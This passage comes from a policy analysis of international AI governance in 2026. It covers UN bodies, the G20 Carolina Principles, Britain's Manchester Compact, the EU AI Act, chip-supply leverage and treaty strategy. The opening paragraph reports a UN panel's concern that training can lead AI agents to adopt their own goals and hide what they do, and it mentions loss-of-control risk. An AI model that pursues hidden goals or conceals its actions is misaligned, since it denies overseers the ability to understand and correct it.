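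The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the Hugging Face attack, the day before Trump's UN speech. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present at OpenAI in July. The panel's default explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The members don't predict a severe loss of control, but they refuse to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

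The brief could be more useful to Trump and Xi than its modest status suggests, because neither government directs the scientists who produced it. The panel includes two Americans and two Chinese members. But it has no right to enter laboratories and would depend on companies for much of the evidence about the next incident.

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the same time as the panel. Every government has an equal seat in the Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports general appeals for adaptive rules, human rights and wider access to AI. China used the meeting to promote its help for developing countries. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, presented its work on governance at the meeting, according to Xinhua's longer Chinese report.

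Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN Global Dialogue, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. Many governments seem more worried about being left without AI than about superintelligence, so anyone who wants their votes for a limit on superintelligence will also have to offer them access to AI.

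Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said getting 193 states to agree was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The UN's telecommunications agency launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission that week, with heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and China's ZTE. The commission is supposed to widen access and build trust, and has no regulatory role.

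### The testing network

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, share methods for testing advanced AI through a network of national institutes that they set up in November 2024. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The drier names probably helped keep the Trump administration involved.

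China is not a member of the network, which does the kind of technical work that Bessent wants to do with Beijing. He could invite Chinese scientists to its meetings or set up something separate. An invitation would save time, but other members might fear for their security, and Beijing might not want to join on terms others had set.

| Body | Output in 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
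| UN scientific panel | First report in July; brief on the Hugging Face attack in September | Voted against appointing it; two Americans serve in a personal capacity | Voted for it; two Chinese members serve |
| UN Global Dialogue | First session in July; the next is in New York in May 2027 | Has a seat, but rejects UN governance of AI | Takes part |
| Network of testing institutes | British guidance on testing planned for July | Member | Not a member |
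| AI summit series | New Delhi declaration in February | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
| G20 | Carolina Principles in September | Host and main author | Endorsed them |

The United States and China have endorsed only non-binding texts on AI, and only one of them belongs to the forum that works most closely on frontier models.

### The Miami G20

The Group of 20 (G20) brings together 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Trump will host its leaders on 14 and 15 December at his golf club in Doral, near Miami. He said that Xi would come, according to the Russian newspaper Аргументы и факты (2026). It would be their fourth meeting since May.

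The United States has used its year chairing the G20 to narrow what the group discusses. It cut the working groups to four, covering growth and deregulation, energy, innovation, and trade, and excluded South Africa altogether, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. AI comes under innovation, and the Americans want to discuss spreading the technology and avoiding rules that differ from country to country. Two delegates complained anonymously in the summer about American priorities, and one said the hosts treated the summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi", as Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*.

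G20 leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles on AI, which their ministers endorsed at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September. The non-binding principles ask governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies and consider what is lost by delaying a useful product, according to Eastland in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. For instance, a medical regulator would deal with medical AI, and a banking regulator with AI in banks.

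No existing regulator is responsible for stopping an AI company from losing control of a model. The principles may allow new regulation to fill this gap. Under them, governments should use existing approaches "where appropriate" and aim new regulation at whatever those approaches cannot address, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. A government could argue that a law on recursive self-improvement fits this exception, but it would have more trouble justifying a new agency to enforce the law.

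Support for the principles is also weaker than the unanimous vote suggests. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission warned at the meeting about attacks by uncontrolled models and insisted on close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Nine days after China endorsed the text, the state-run portal China.com.cn published a commentary with a headline about the selfish American calculations hidden in the text. Within three weeks, the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany and Turkey, all G20 members, had signed an appeal for a new international institution to oversee frontier AI.

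### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four elements:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
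3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The second and third elements could become rules fairly soon, since the leading American companies have already promised to hire outside auditors. The fourth is an aspiration. The first could be much more demanding than it sounds. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If developers had to show that people could always step in, they might have to stop training such systems until that evidence existed. Burnham hasn't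 drawn that conclusion in public. He calls recursive self-improvement a "dangerous tipping point" but hasn't proposed a pause or a cap on compute.

This vagueness may help Burnham get signatures. His core principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, is almost identical to Xi's, so Beijing could accept it without changing anything. Trump could accept it too if each country enforced it in its own way. A compact that Trump and Xi signed on those terms would be useful mainly as a basis for later rules.

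Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He told the UN in September that small G20 working groups had succeeded then in setting principles for each country to carry out, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The G20 went on to create the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates bank regulation without a treaty or any power to fine. This shows that governments can coordinate without the "globalist" control that Trump objects to. But in 2008 the crisis had already happened, and every large country had banks and regulators. Most G20 members have no frontier AI laboratory, and Burnham, who wants international principles before a British AI law, will be asking other countries for checks that Britain does not yet impose.

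Burnham is also short of time. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. In September, Amodei warned of a dangerous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months, which would be before the summit. Burnham admits that the world can't wait until then, and he asked the AI Security Institute to publish proposed technical standards before the leaders meet in Miami.

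India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had already asked the G20 for a compact in November 2025, with human oversight, safety by design and transparency among its principles, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. Burnham might do well to share the credit with Modi, whose support would make the compact look less like a project of rich countries.

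### Rules for the European market

The European Union has the strictest binding rules on frontier AI of any large market. Its AI Act sets extra requirements for any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers must test the model for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules, and it can order a model off the market. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, on high-risk uses such as recruitment, until at least the end of 2027.

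The EU's AI Act imposes the same duties on American and Chinese developers if they want European customers, so it already does a little of what a treaty would do. It also gives Washington and Beijing an example of a threshold and a reporting duty. But like China's rules, the Act mainly covers models that reach the market, so it would barely apply to a model that a laboratory kept for internal use.

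The fines may not be large enough either. A company with $100 billion in annual sales would risk $3 billion, which is painful but small compared with what investors expect the winner of the AI race to earn. Removing a model from the European market would hurt the company more, but it would also hurt the European businesses that use the model. Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminate against American companies. The EU can probably keep its current rules, but it would meet much more resistance if it used them to force a slowdown on the United States.

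### Control of chipmaking equipment

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies other essential tools and chemicals, Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that goes into them. Neither superpower could quickly replace these suppliers. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, partly because of American pressure.

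The same countries could in theory refuse to supply the United States until it accepted limits, but they almost certainly won't. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all depend on American protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts whose export Washington controls. A refusal would also work slowly, because data centres could keep using their existing chips for years.

These countries would be much more useful in enforcing an agreement that both superpowers had accepted. They could count chips and machines where they are made, and inspectors would need those counts anyway. They could also punish a violator by withholding the regular maintenance and spare parts that ASML's machines need, which would have an effect sooner than a ban on new sales. The Dutch government endorsed September's appeal on frontier AI, so it may be willing to discuss such a role.

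### Hosting talks and sharing tests

Trump and Xi hardly need a broker to meet, but their officials might. Switzerland hosted the 2024 talks on AI. A neutral country could also hold exercises for the incident channel or store inspection records that neither side wanted the other to keep. Britain, which Burnham calls an "honest broker", would be an awkward choice for either task, because China knows it shares intelligence with the United States. Singapore, which has good relations with both powers and belongs to the testing network, might find it easier.

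Britain has a better claim to influence through testing. The AI Security Institute evaluated Claude Mythos in April and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Other governments wanted to learn how the institute had tested it. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Technology Secretary Liz Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as partners. Britain and Canada have since agreed to develop compatible security standards and to consider exchanging staff and coordinating their tests, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

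A third country's test results could also help persuade a leader who doubts the danger, since Trump might listen to an ally sooner than to Amodei. But testers need access to the models, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest one from the British institute. The institute works by agreement with companies, so it can do little when one of them refuses. Parliament could require access to models on sale in Britain, though again not to those that a company keeps in California.

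### A coalition that starts without them

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the September appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Twenty-two leaders backed it, including those of Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. The signatories want companies to accept compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

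The last function is the most original. Governments would agree in advance on a level of model ability that would trigger talks, so that in an emergency nobody would first have to persuade the others to meet. The signatories have not chosen any thresholds, and they would need the companies' test results to know when a model had crossed one.

President Emmanuel Macron of France organised a separate appeal on 9 November, which seven companies joined, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. They promised to disclose known risks and plan how to shut down their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The appeal has no timetable or penalties, but it shows that foreign governments can work with American laboratories while the White House opposes global rules. Dealing with them directly may be the quickest way for these governments to get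 information.

Some researchers want these countries to build frontier AI as well as regulate it. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) argues that mid-sized economies otherwise have to choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind. It calls them "AI bridge powers" and proposes that they pool their compute, energy, talent and data to develop competitive models. In June, they experienced the effects of dependence when the American order on foreign users took Anthropic's newest models offline. Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*, though he was glad that American officials saw the danger in frontier models.

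A shared laboratory would give its members experts and a say in negotiations, but it would also add another competitor to the race. By the UN panel's figures, even if every country outside the United States and China joined, the laboratory would start with less than a seventh of America's supercomputing power, so it would be under pressure to cut corners to catch up. Members could reduce that risk by promising from the start to stop wherever the United States and China agreed to stop. They would then have something to offer in negotiations, which most of them lack now.

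### Two countries first, or many?

There are two main ways to reach a wide agreement. The United States and China could settle the terms and then ask others to join, or a broad group could write an agreement that the two could join later.

The case for starting with the United States and China is mainly practical. They have nine-tenths of the supercomputing power, and only two governments would have to agree. Trump also prefers this format. According to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*, even UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that the governments with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility, and he asked Washington and Beijing for a dialogue like the one between Cold War rivals. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) also sees reciprocal risk reduction as a pragmatic starting point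 for the great powers.

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then bargained and, in return for joining, got promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and of eventual disarmament. Nearly every state joined, but India refused, partly because the treaty let only five countries keep nuclear weapons.

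An AI treaty written by Trump and Xi could provoke the same complaint, especially if it held other countries well below the level of AI that the United States and China had already reached. The two leaders might also accept weaker safety terms in return for concessions on soybeans or chips, and no other government would be there to object. A deal that depended on the two of them could also end when either left office, just as Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement that his predecessors had joined.

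Starting with many countries would produce fairer terms, and the work could begin at once. Officials could agree on definitions, test methods and incident reports while Trump was still opposed, so a later president could join without starting from nothing. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and Clare, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a version of this. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and a way of making decisions, then add detailed obligations in later protocols. States protected the ozone layer this way, agreeing to a vague convention in 1985 and firm limits on chemicals two years later.

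Broad treaties have done less when the most powerful countries stayed out. The United States supported the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but it never joined the 1997 ban on landmines, and neither did Russia or China. Canada and Norway helped lead the campaign for that ban, and more than 160 countries joined, though Finland left in January 2026 because it feared Russia. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Such bans can still make a weapon less acceptable, but a limit on superintelligence needs to do more, because a single laboratory outside it could defeat its purpose.

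A broad agreement would also need a rule for when it takes effect. If it started without the United States and China, its members would be limiting work that mostly happens elsewhere, but requiring both to join first would let either one block it by doing nothing. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and the United States and China are among those that haven't.

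Starting with only the United States and China therefore looks like the more promising way to limit development while Trump is president, until January 2029. Other governments can already make incident reporting and testing useful without those two countries. The two approaches could also be combined. Trump and Xi have promised guardrails without saying what they are, and their officials could borrow definitions from the testing network or the Manchester Compact without acknowledging the source. Other governments would then have some influence over the text before they were asked to sign it. They would probably still want what the non-nuclear states asked for in the 1960s, and many would sign only if they got access to the models that the two countries already have.
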